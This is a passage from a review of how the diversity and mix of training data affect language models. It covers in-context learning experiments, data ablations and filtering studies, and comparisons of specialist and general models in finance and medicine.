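The failure at right angles is compatible with the success on the sphere, because a wide cap includes tasks that point in every direction and no task on the sphere is at right angles to all of them. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that diverse tasks can make a simplified transformer generalise to tasks with zero probability in training. In the same analysis, diversity speeds up training only if the tasks share some structure.

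However, Yadlowsky and colleagues used only two function families at a time. A model trained on hundreds of families, including some sums, might learn to form new sums. Their results are evidence against transfer from a narrow mixture, and they themselves suggest that broad coverage of functions is critical.

### The cost of diversity when training is short

Varied data can take longer to learn from. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) measured this delay with a small artificial language of 100 facts, each a pair of tokens, and 10 templates, which supply the filler around a fact. In English, a fact might link "France" to "Paris", and the templates would be different ways of phrasing the sentence. The study varied how many templates each fact appeared in, from one to nine, while all facts appeared about equally often, as did all templates. It then tested whether a small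 transformer could complete a fact in a template where the model had never seen that fact.

After about 3,000 training steps, models with an intermediate level of diversity did best. Models with the highest diversity had learned less, even in familiar templates, but they had caught up by 16,000 steps. Models trained on each fact in only one or two templates never recovered, however long they trained, except in a version of the language where facts always appeared in the same positions, which provided a strong cue for locating them.

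The low-diversity models scored almost perfectly on familiar combinations, so a developer who tested only those would have chosen the wrong training data. The same network succeeded with more varied data, so limited capacity did not cause the failure on unfamiliar combinations. Behnia and colleagues then kept the internal features of a model trained on varied data and retrained only its output layer on the low-diversity data, and this model generalised well. When they let the features change too, performance fell, much as fine-tuning on ImageNet removed most of CLIP's extra robustness.

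More tasks can also reduce accuracy on the training tasks. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) found this for a learner with fixed features, even as the learner improved on new tasks. A learner that could adapt its features mainly improved on new tasks.

### Vocabulary size and abstract rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied the words in a task instead of the number of tasks. Their models had to complete patterns of the form ABA or ABB. For example, "pen cup" should continue with "pen" after "cat dog cat" and with "cup" after "cat dog dog". A model could learn the abstract rule or rely on statistics about particular words.

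To find out which, Li and Webb replaced the model's internal representation of one rule with that of the other. The *flip rate* is how often the model then gave the answer the other rule requires. A high rate means the model uses a representation of the rule that doesn't depend on the words. They trained each model on 2 million prompts and measured the flip rate when the model first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

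| Words in the vocabulary | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 5% |
| 500 or more | close to 100% |

With the amount of data fixed, a wider vocabulary evidently encouraged the abstract rule. Vocabulary size also affected performance in another set of models, for which some words always appeared as A during training and others always appeared as B. When the researchers swapped these roles, models with 100-word vocabularies failed, but those with larger vocabularies did not. Networks without attention, the component that lets a transformer compare words, showed the same pattern, so the data mattered more than the design.

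Diversity was not strictly necessary, because models trained with 50 or 100 words eventually developed the abstract rule if training continued long after they reached high accuracy. Li and Webb also report that using 10 rules instead of 2 raised the flip rate at 100 words from 5 to 95 per cent. This comparison is less controlled, because the 10 rules were five-word patterns and the original two were three-word patterns.

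### What carries over to language models

The thresholds found in these experiments do not carry over to other settings. The threshold was about 94 tasks for Markov chains and over 16,000 for linear functions, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks at all. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to represent their functions as tokens, as in a language model's input, but could not get the model to learn much. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general models, notes that this evidence comes from narrower settings than in-context learning in general.

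It is also unclear which toy result a real task resembles. To a model trained on novels, a contract might be like another linear function with different coefficients, and enough varied novels could then prepare the model for it. The experiments would support the new-task claim in that case. But a contract might instead be like the sum of a line and a wave, and the experiments would then count against the claim. No one has a measure of similarity between texts that could determine which case applies.

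The toy models give a plausible explanation of in-context learning in language models. Ordinary next-token training can produce a general procedure that nobody designed when there are too many tasks to memorise easily. A language model trained on many different tables of numbers might learn to continue such tables for the same reason. Li and Webb's work provides a modest link to real models. The parts of their networks that infer the rule resemble parts that earlier researchers found in large language models, but the parts that apply the rule to new words do not.

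The most important finding for practice is that more data can't always make up for a lack of variety. Below the threshold, extra examples of the same tasks made models worse at new ones. This is a counterexample to the view that quantity alone produces generalisation, and it fits what *Probing Across Time* found about extra Wikipedia text. Experiments on small models can't show whether any real pretraining corpus is narrow enough for extra data to cause this harm.

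## Pretraining experiments that change the mix of data

Researchers can find out what one kind of text contributes to a language model by changing the training data, for example by removing medical papers or adding code, then training a new model and comparing it with the old one. These ablations are expensive, so most use models with at most a few billion parameters, and some researchers train only one model on each mixture. The ablations still test the spillover claim far more directly than experiments on toy functions do.

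### Removing one source at a time

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, sorted the Pile's 22 sources into nine groups. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the whole Pile and nine more, each with a different group removed. They then fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions and tested it on 27 other question sets. The table gives the change in score relative to the model trained on the whole Pile.

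| Group removed | Share of the Pile | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | Wikipedia questions | Average, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6 | −5.9 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| Books | 7% | 0.0 | −1.6 | −3.5 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 7% | −1.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| PubMed (biomedical research) | 15% | −5.8 | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Legal | 9% | +0.4 | +0.8 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
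| Wikipedia | 2% | +0.2 | +0.9 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −1.2 | +1.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Academic | 13% | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Social | 1% | +0.1 | +3.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |

Broad data was sometimes more useful than data matched to the test. Removing Common Crawl lowered the score on academic questions by 5.9, whereas removing the academic papers didn't lower it. Removing books lowered the score on Wikipedia questions more than removing Wikipedia did. The main exception was medicine, where removing PubMed lowered the score on biomedical questions by 5.8. That was more than removing Common Crawl did, although Common Crawl makes up nearly twice as much of the Pile.

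Longpre and colleagues think that the web and books cover so many subjects that a model can learn academic material without academic papers. If so, Common Crawl helped because it contained relevant pages. That is a good argument for wide coverage but a weaker one for the idea that irrelevant pages help.

Each removal also left the model with less data. This can't explain the whole pattern, because removing the books lowered scores by 2.7 on average, while removing nearly three times as much code and mathematics lowered them by 0.1. It may explain part of the effect of removing Common Crawl, the largest group. Chance is a more serious problem, because there was only one model per condition and most of the smaller differences in the table could be noise. For example, removing the social group, which is only 1 per cent of the Pile, changed scores in individual domains by anything from −3.7 to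 +3.5. The results for PubMed and Common Crawl are more secure, since the PubMed effect is large and the Common Crawl effect appeared in every domain.

An earlier paper, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, gives more support to pretraining on data that matches the task. A model pretrained on 20 GB of Wikipedia and books scored 73.2 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. One pretrained on 17 GB of web pages, chosen by the same rule as WebText, scored 71.4. Most of the advantage came from a reading test that takes many of its passages from fiction, which the books covered well. Pretraining on news articles also helped with a reading test built from news. The narrower corpus was better only where it suited the questions. On GLUE, an older collection of tests, the model trained on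 web pages scored slightly higher (84.0 against 83.7).

### Code as non-domain data

Computer code has little in common with conversation or news, so adding it to the training data is a clear test of whether data from outside a model's domain helps. Many developers believe that code helps, but models trained with code have usually also had more training. For example, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, compared a model trained on about 42 billion tokens, including code, with text-only models trained on about 26.5 billion.

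Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the two effects. Their *competitive* design replaces text with code and keeps the total fixed, while their *additive* design adds code to a fixed amount of text. They also trained text-only models on the same totals as in the additive design. When code makes up half of the data, the amounts are as follows.

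| Training set | Text tokens | Code tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 billion | 0 | 132 billion |
| Competitive, half code | 66 billion | 66 billion | 132 billion |
| Additive, half code | 132 billion | 132 billion | 264 billion |
| Text-only comparison | 264 billion | 0 | 264 billion |

Having less text to learn from could explain a loss in the competitive design but not in the additive one. Comparing the last two rows shows whether extra code helps more than extra text. The researchers trained five 374-million-parameter models on each mixture.

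Code helped with tasks that have a formal answer. In one, the model turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies who ate what, and the test puts familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. In a version with simpler formulas, a straight line fitted to scores on the hardest cases rose by 14.7 percentage points between no code and all code in the competitive design. It rose by 16.5 points in the additive design, although the actual mixtures there stopped at half code. On these cases, models given extra code also beat models given the same amount of extra text, which is real spillover because the more useful data came from outside the task's domain. Petty and colleagues found that the models had not merely learned to balance their brackets.

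Arithmetic improved too, although in the competitive design accuracy peaked when code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the data.

Models trained on more code were worse at other tasks: turning active English sentences into passive ones, finding the shared root of a group of words, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. This happened even in the additive design, where the models saw as much text as before, so a shortage of text can't be the whole reason. Because the models had so few parameters, the code may have taken up capacity that they would otherwise have used for facts and grammar.

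Petty and colleagues concluded that code helps on balance, but their evidence is thin. They tested the models on the non-programming tasks in BigBench, a large and varied collection. In the comparison they report most fully, a larger share of code significantly increased the spread of results across tasks and raised the gains on the tasks that benefited most, but the average effect was not significant.

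Results were similar for somewhat larger models, of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, reported that adding code raised scores by up to 8.2 per cent on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2 per cent on world knowledge, compared with training on text alone. But world knowledge scores fell as the share of code grew, and performance on language tasks fell once code exceeded a quarter of the data.

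The benefit of code may come from its orderly structure. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran 3,331 experiments in which they fine-tuned models on altered versions of the same code. Damaging the code's structure hurt performance more than damaging its meaning did, especially on mathematics and programming tasks. Pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real code. They didn't test pretraining, but if the results hold there, other highly structured text might help as much as code.

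In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine data mixtures containing 25, 35 or 45 per cent code. Models trained on more code tended to be less accurate on tests of physical common sense. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to use everyday objects, the correlation between the share of code and accuracy was −0.77 for the larger model. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, it was −0.8 or stronger at both sizes. Models trained on more code tended to be more accurate on questions about people's motives and reactions (0.51) and, weakly, on general common sense (0.24). Fan and colleagues suggest that code contains few descriptions of the physical world but gives models practice in abstract logic.

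The physical losses are much better established than the social gains. With only nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and the correlations for both social gains are well below that. Other parts of the mix also changed with the share of code. As code rose from 25 to 45 per cent, web pages fell from 65 to 25 per cent, and reference works and other curated text rose from 10 to 30 per cent. Web pages include many recipes and repair guides, so losing them could explain the lower physical scores just as well as adding code could.

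### Reweighting the web by topic and format

A developer who has decided to use web pages still has to choose how many of each kind to include. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a tool called WebOrganizer that labels each page with one of 24 topics, such as health or history, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. To find a good balance of topics, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts a model's results from its mixture. They did the same for formats, then combined the topic and format mixtures.

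The researchers tuned the data mix for two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag. MMLU scores were best with extra science, history and health pages, while HellaSwag scores were best with extra pages about home, hobbies and fashion and many more tutorials. A compromise between the two mixes raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.6. The models with and without this mix were each trained on 29 billion tokens from the same cleaned crawl.

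The average score on the seven tests not used for tuning also rose, by 3.2 points. However, much of this improvement may come from the extra science pages chosen for MMLU, because the three that consist of school science questions gained 5.8 points on average, while the other four gained only 1.3.

Both models drew on the same collection of pages and trained for the same length of time, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Sampling the web in its natural proportions evidently wastes some of the training. Those proportions depend on what people happen to publish, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a particular set of tasks.

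### What quality filters remove

Quality filters select individual pages rather than whole topics. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a developer trains a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, ranks every page by the classifier's score and keeps the top share. Which pages remain depends on what the developer considers good. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, is filtered for pages that a language model would rate as educational. The filter for another corpus, DCLM, gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

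Wettig and colleagues found that reweighting and filtering work well together.

| Filter | Average score | With topics and formats reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic cleaning only | 51.6 | 54.6 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2 | 56.2 |
| DCLM | 55.1 | 56.1 |

Much of the gain from an education filter comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. When Wettig and colleagues picked pages at random but matched FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats, they got 84 per cent of the filter's gain. The same method recovered only 35 per cent of the gain from the DCLM filter, which must depend more on choosing the right pages within each topic.

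Filtering also made both models worse at predicting ordinary web pages, although they answered more test questions correctly. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 12.1 to 14.7 with FineWeb-Edu and to 14.0 with DCLM.

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much such filters narrow a corpus. They sorted 50 million pages from each of several corpora into 26 topics. The three largest topics made up 48.2 per cent of FineWeb-Edu but 26.5 per cent of CuraWeb, their own corpus. They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens from each corpus. The table converts entropy, their measure of spread, into the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy.

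| Corpus | Equivalent number of topics | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 13.3 | 44.3 |
| Dolma 3 | 17.0 | 45.3 |
| CuraWeb | 19.6 | 48.1 |
| DCLM | 19.8 | 46.3 |
| Nemotron-CC | 20.8 | 45.7 |

The raw crawl has a value of 21.7. FineWeb-Edu was the narrowest corpus and gave the lowest average, as we would expect if breadth helps. But DCLM and Nemotron-CC were slightly broader than CuraWeb and scored about two points lower, so something other than breadth must explain CuraWeb's lead. Its developers also changed how they cleaned pages, removed duplicates and chose what to keep. For example, they relaxed a common rule that rejects any page with too few alphabetic characters, because it removes pages full of formulas as well as garbled text. In their last step they favoured informative pages and uncrowded subjects, which worked better than choosing at random, although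 it made the corpus slightly less even.

The two studies got different results with education filters. FineWeb-Edu raised the MMLU score from 30.3 to 34.3 in the experiments by Wettig and colleagues, but in the CuraWeb comparison it gave the lowest MMLU score of the five corpora, 28.0, and guessing would give 25. The studies used different models and different ways of asking the questions, and scores so close to guessing are a poor basis for ranking corpora.

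Mild filtering seems safer than strict filtering. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 9 per cent of a cleaned web crawl that a classifier rated worst, average scores on their question sets rose by 2.5. Removing the worst 54 per cent raised them by only 0.7, and scores on questions about books fell by 6.7. Filtering out toxic text lowered scores on average. Removing the most toxic 39 per cent lowered scores by 2.7 on questions unrelated to toxicity, but also made the models less likely to produce toxic text.

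Microsoft's phi models are the best-known case for strict selection. Gunasekar and colleagues introduced the first, the 1.3-billion-parameter phi-1, in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023). They trained it to write Python on about 6 billion tokens of filtered code and web text, plus about 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. It solved 50.6 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and did better than many larger models trained on far more data.

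This is strong evidence that a small, well-chosen corpus can be enough for a narrow job. It is weaker evidence against breadth in general, because GPT-3.5 passed on some of what it had learned from a broad corpus. The final round of training, on short exercises much like the test problems, also raised the score from 29 to 50.6 per cent. When Microsoft extended the approach to general-purpose models, it added filtered web pages. In its 2024 report on phi-3, Microsoft acknowledged low scores on a trivia test and attributed them to the model's limited capacity for storing facts.

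### Choosing a mixture by formula

Wettig and colleagues, like Olmo 3's developers, used small models to predict which mixture would work best. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) sets out a general form of this method. For each domain *i*, the researcher uses the small models' results to fit a function *f*ᵢ that predicts the loss from the mixture. The chosen mixture is then

$$h^{*} = \arg\min_{h} \sum_i w_i\, f_i(h \mid N, D)$$

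where *h* lists the share of training data from each domain, *w*ᵢ is how much the developer cares about domain *i*, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

Suppose a law firm gives the loss on contracts a weight of 0.9 and the loss on novels a weight of 0.1, and that the avoidable loss on each is proportional to 1/√*h*ᵢ, where *h*ᵢ is its share of the training data, so that neither kind of text helps with the other. The best mixture is then 81 per cent contracts and 19 per cent novels. Novels get more than their weight because the first few teach the model much more than the last few contracts do. If the firm cared only about contracts, the best mixture under the formula would contain no novels, unless experiments with the small models had shown that novels reduce the loss on contracts. Fitting such a formula therefore also measures spillover between kinds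 of text.

A data mixture can be chosen to suit a target domain outside the training data. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) describes fitting a law to the loss on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers that was not in the pretraining data. The researchers used the law to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 150 billion tokens. They also compared two forms of law on multimodal data. In the additive form, the effect of the mixture is separate from the effects of model size and data quantity, so the same mixture is best at every scale. In the joint form, the best mixture can change with scale. Both forms predicted results about equally well, which would make small experiments a reliable guide to large ones.

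Small experiments can give misleading results. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the apparent importance of each domain shifts as the amount of data grows, and that patterns seen with little data fail at full scale. Fan and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with more lightly filtered web text. FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion.

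Automatic methods can also optimise for the wrong goal. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 per cent of the training data and kept the rest fixed. A program adjusted the shares of three sources during training according to the model's loss. Within 5,000 steps it had cut the source most relevant to code to below 5 per cent, and the resulting model did worse on code than all three models trained on comparable fixed mixtures. The researchers recommend keeping the relevant source dominant and choosing shares by their effect on the target task, which means limiting breadth when a model has one known purpose.

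### Interference between languages

A multilingual corpus is broad in a different way, because it may cover the same subjects in many languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau and colleagues (2020) held model size fixed and increased the number of languages. Adding languages at first improved performance on those with little text, but beyond a certain number, performance fell on most languages. Average accuracy on a sentence-reasoning test fell from 71.8 per cent with 7 languages to 67.7 per cent with 100. The researchers called this the "curse of multilinguality" and found that a larger model reduced it.

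*When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (Chang et al., 2023) trained thousands of very small models covering about 250 languages. Adding a moderate amount of text in other languages could help a language with little data as much as increasing its own text by up to a third, and it helped more when the languages had similar grammar. Languages with plenty of data consistently did worse in multilingual training. These results fit the theory of learning from different domains, which predicts that data from outside a domain is most useful when data from the domain itself is scarce.

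These losses may depend mainly on model size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with training on only the 28 per cent that a language detector classed as English. It measured how well the models predicted English text. A model with 15 million parameters did better with the English pages alone, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the whole sample, provided they trained on it enough times. The additional pages, most of them presumably in other languages, helped these models predict English.

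### How much to throw away

Mohri and colleagues ran the same comparison with four other filters, including the strict one used for DCLM, which keeps 2.1 per cent of the crawl. Each time, they again found that the unfiltered sample went from the worst choice with little computing power to the best with enough.

When Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, large models (330 million parameters) eventually did better than they had without those pages. A model can still learn from a jumbled page containing "France", "capital" and "Paris" that the three are connected. Strings of invented words were less useful, but they did less harm to larger models.

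This result is the best evidence for training on everything, but it applies to developers who are short of data. The strict filter left only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, so a model trained on them saw the same pages over and over, while a model trained on the unfiltered sample kept seeing new text. Most developers today have more data than they need. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, kept only one web page in 80. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of one large crawl could beat using a moderately strict filter once training reaches about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3 needed. This estimate extrapolates very far from their largest sample, which was 10 billion tokens.

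At realistic computing budgets, selecting data still works much better than training on everything. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple ranked web pages by their similarity to practice questions from ten standard tests and trained on the most similar tenth. They fitted scaling laws to more than 500 models and found that this method matched the accuracy of unfiltered data with about a fifth of the computing power, and that of DCLM's filtered corpus with about half.

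The range of tests used to select the data also mattered. Models trained on pages chosen to resemble the ten tests did very well on those tests but lost some broader ability. When the researchers instead chose pages that resembled 39 other, more varied tests, the models still matched or beat the standard filters on the original ten. Selecting for varied tests therefore prepared the models for tests that hadn't been used to choose the data, though these were still familiar question-and-answer tests.

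The best share of pages to keep grew with training compute. At 10²⁰ operations, the top 3 per cent of pages worked best. If the trend continues, the top 30 per cent would work best at 10²³ operations, which is more than the study used for its largest models. This trend and the results from Mohri and colleagues fit the theory that broad data hurts small models because their capacity is limited.

For a developer with more text than computing power, learning from "everything" should mean covering every subject and format that might matter and choosing carefully within each. Using all the available text makes sense only when the good text runs out. A developer with one narrow purpose should give most of the mixture to data from that domain, because non-domain data helped some tasks and harmed others. Nearly all of these experiments used models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The balance moves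 towards breadth as models grow, so the largest models can probably use more of the web than these results suggest.

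## Specialist and general models compared in finance and medicine

A bank or hospital that wants a language model has to choose among already trained models, which usually differ in more than their training data. The most informative comparisons of training data hold most other factors fixed.

### BloombergGPT against general models of its time

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter language model that the data company Bloomberg built for financial work. Its training corpus held 363 billion tokens of financial text, about 51 per cent of the total. Most of this came from web pages, and the rest was news, company filings, press releases and Bloomberg's own articles. The other 345 billion tokens were general text, including the Pile and Wikipedia. Because almost half the corpus was general, the results can't show how a model trained only on financial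 text would have performed.

Wu and colleagues compared it with three general models. Most of the tests use F1, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a model finds more of the right answers and gives fewer wrong ones. In the sentiment tests, a model judges whether a text is good or bad news for a company or country. This isn't always obvious, since investors may welcome a headline about 10,000 job cuts. In entity recognition, a model picks out the names of people, places and organisations.

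| | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 51 billion | 20 billion | 66 billion | 176 billion |
| Training tokens | 569 billion | 472 billion | 300 billion | 366 billion |
| Relative computing power | 1 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Public finance tests (average) | 62.5 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 54.4 |
| Bloomberg's sentiment tests | 62.5 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 33.4 |
| Bloomberg's entity-recognition tests | 62.6 | 59.8 | 58.1 | 64.8 |

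OPT is the closest model to BloombergGPT in size, but BloombergGPT trained on nearly twice as many tokens. BloombergGPT scored 8 points higher than BLOOM on the public tests, even though BLOOM has the same design and used more than twice the computing power. However, only about a third of BLOOM's training text was English. The financial data probably helped BloombergGPT, but Bloomberg did not train a matching model on general text alone, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

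BloombergGPT's large lead on Bloomberg's own sentiment tests is less reliable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the model had probably seen the test documents during training, though without the labels.

Specialist data may be most useful when general corpora lack it. Wu and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted financial documents written after BloombergGPT's training data ended. BloombergGPT did best on every kind of document, and its lead was largest on company filings, which made up only 2 per cent of its corpus. They think this is because filings are usually PDF files, which the general corpora left out.

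### GPT-4 and the effect of scale

A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's general models on the same five public tests. The last column of the table shows results for much smaller models, each fine-tuned for one test.

| Test | BloombergGPT | Best older general model | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned for the test |
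|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 50 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named target | 75 | 53 | 78 | 88 | 87 |
| Headlines about gold | 82 | 79 | 75 | 86 | 95 |
| Entity recognition | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 | 83 |
| Questions on earnings reports | 43 | 36 | 60 | 76 | 61 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on every test except entity recognition. They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper, and the two teams may have used different test sentences, but most of GPT-4's margins are too wide for that to change the result.

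Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did better because it is larger. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size or training data, and also trained it on human feedback, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of broad training data. As a rough comparison, GPT-4 averaged 10 points more than ChatGPT on these tests, while BloombergGPT averaged 8 more than BLOOM. Both OpenAI models are general, so one round of improvements to general models raised scores slightly more than Bloomberg's financial corpus did. GPT-4 may also have been trained on a lot of financial text, in which case its higher scores are not evidence that non-domain data helps with finance.

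Narrow fine-tuning still worked best for headlines and entity recognition, but its performance could fall sharply when the training data didn't resemble the test data. The entity recogniser that scored 83 was trained on financial agreements much like those in the test, while the same kind of model trained on general text scored 17.

### Finance models in 2025 and 2026

Specialist finance models are now often built by giving a general model extra financial training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that training helps, using 973 financial documents, mostly Chinese, that contained 4,123 planted errors, such as a growth rate that contradicted a later table. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored an F1 of 9.9 at finding the errors. Of two finance models built from it, DianJin-R1 scored higher, at 15.8, and Fin-R1 scored lower, at 3.2.

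A newer general model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, scored 40.0, GPT-4o scored 48.3, and human experts scored 63.6. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B scored 17.4, barely more than DianJin-R1. Most of its lead therefore came from reasoning before it answered, so the lead is weak evidence about the breadth of its training data. GPT-4o's score may be inflated because He and colleagues used it to write and filter the errors.

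Other comparisons favour specialists. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its finance models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, beat general Qwen3 models of the same sizes on finance tests without getting worse at mathematics. The review *LLMs4All* (2025) describes a benchmark, based on a study of 804 users, on which finance models with 7 and 14 billion parameters beat general ones. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these findings: financial training helps a lot with simple tasks such as classifying sentiment, but doesn't close the gap to the leading general models in complex reasoning. Its own trial compared small finance models with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap may again be due to size. Both general models are from 2024, and their successors are far stronger.

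### Medical language models against their own starting points

The comparison is cleaner in medicine because the specialist and general models usually have the same size and design. Most medical language models come from *continued pretraining*, in which developers take a finished general model and train it further on medical text, mainly research articles from the PubMed database.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with the general models they came from, using 13 sets of medical questions with fixed answers. A small change in a prompt's layout can alter a model's score, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. For most models, they therefore tried 11 layouts with each of 10 sets of worked examples and kept the combination that scored best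 on practice questions. They counted one model as better than the other only if the difference was statistically significant.

In the 3-shot setting, where the prompt contains three worked examples, the medical models won 12.1 per cent of comparisons, tied in 49.8 per cent and lost 38.2 per cent. Results varied widely between models. BioMistral-7B won 46 per cent of its comparisons and lost none, though it and the general model it was adapted from were both fairly weak. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92 per cent.

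The losses probably overstate the damage to medical knowledge. When the researchers forced every model to answer with one of the option letters, the medical models lost only 14.7 per cent of comparisons and tied in 74.1 per cent, so many of the original losses were probably failures to answer in the required form. The extra medical training seems to have had little effect on most of the models' medical knowledge.

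### Why earlier papers reported gains

Many developers had reported that continued pretraining helped, but some had compared their medical model with a general model of a different size or design, or had fine-tuned only one of the two models for the test. Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of two other habits. When they chose the prompt to suit the medical model, used the same prompt for its general parent, and counted any higher score as a win, the medical models' win rate without worked examples in the prompt rose from 9.4 to 70.5 per cent. Two equally good models would each win about half the time under this scoring, so much of the apparent success was noise.

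The general models' training data probably already included much of the medical text, since the Pile and other common corpora contain PubMed articles. These articles help, as removing them from the Pile lowered scores on biomedical questions, but training on them again may add little.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ten medical models and to questions about hospital notes. On these questions the medical models won 26.7 per cent of 3-shot comparisons and lost 56.7 per cent. Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and broken grammar, so training on PubMed articles prepares a model poorly for them. The researchers also fine-tuned the medical and general versions of each model on each test's training questions. The medical versions then did only 1.6 per cent better on average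 on questions of medical knowledge, and did no better on questions about hospital notes.

*Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) reports a worse failure on published case reports, where the medical model OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30 per cent and the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3 per cent. The gap overstates the harm from medical training because, according to Jeong and colleagues, OpenBioLLM-8B was built from the base version of Llama 3, which lacked the Instruct version's extra training in following instructions. At 70 billion parameters, medical and general models scored about the same.

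Continued pretraining has worked better in German. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pretraining Bridge the Performance Gap*, collected German medical pages from a large web corpus and trained general models on them. The 7-billion-parameter models improved greatly on German medical tests, and their win rate against a general model of 24 billion parameters rose about 3.5-fold. But the adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

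### Hospital records

The strongest argument for specialist language models comes from training on records that no web corpus contains. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens of records from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens of web text, with the two sources sampled equally. Training the 1-billion-parameter version would cost about $180,000 at commercial prices.

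They tested the models on five prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning, Lang1 did about as well as guessing. After fine-tuning, the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 beat a fine-tuned general model with 70 billion parameters by 3.6 to 6.8 points of AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100).

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the two models differently, using a method for the 70-billion-parameter model that takes less compute and adjusts only a small share of its parameters. The fairer comparison is with Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of Lang1's size that had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens. Lang1 outperformed it too, in both New York and Boston. When the researchers fine-tuned both models on records from a Boston hospital and tested them there, Lang1 scored 67.7 on predicting readmission and Llama 58.3.

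Earlier studies disagree about whether models trained on hospital records outperform general models, partly because the general models kept changing. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* found that small models trained on hospital notes clearly beat large general models that were only prompted. *ClinicRealm* (2024) found that newer general models such as DeepSeek-R1, without any fine-tuning, predicted deaths and readmissions better than older, much smaller models trained on hospital notes. Training on private data evidently does not guarantee a lasting advantage.

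### Medical images

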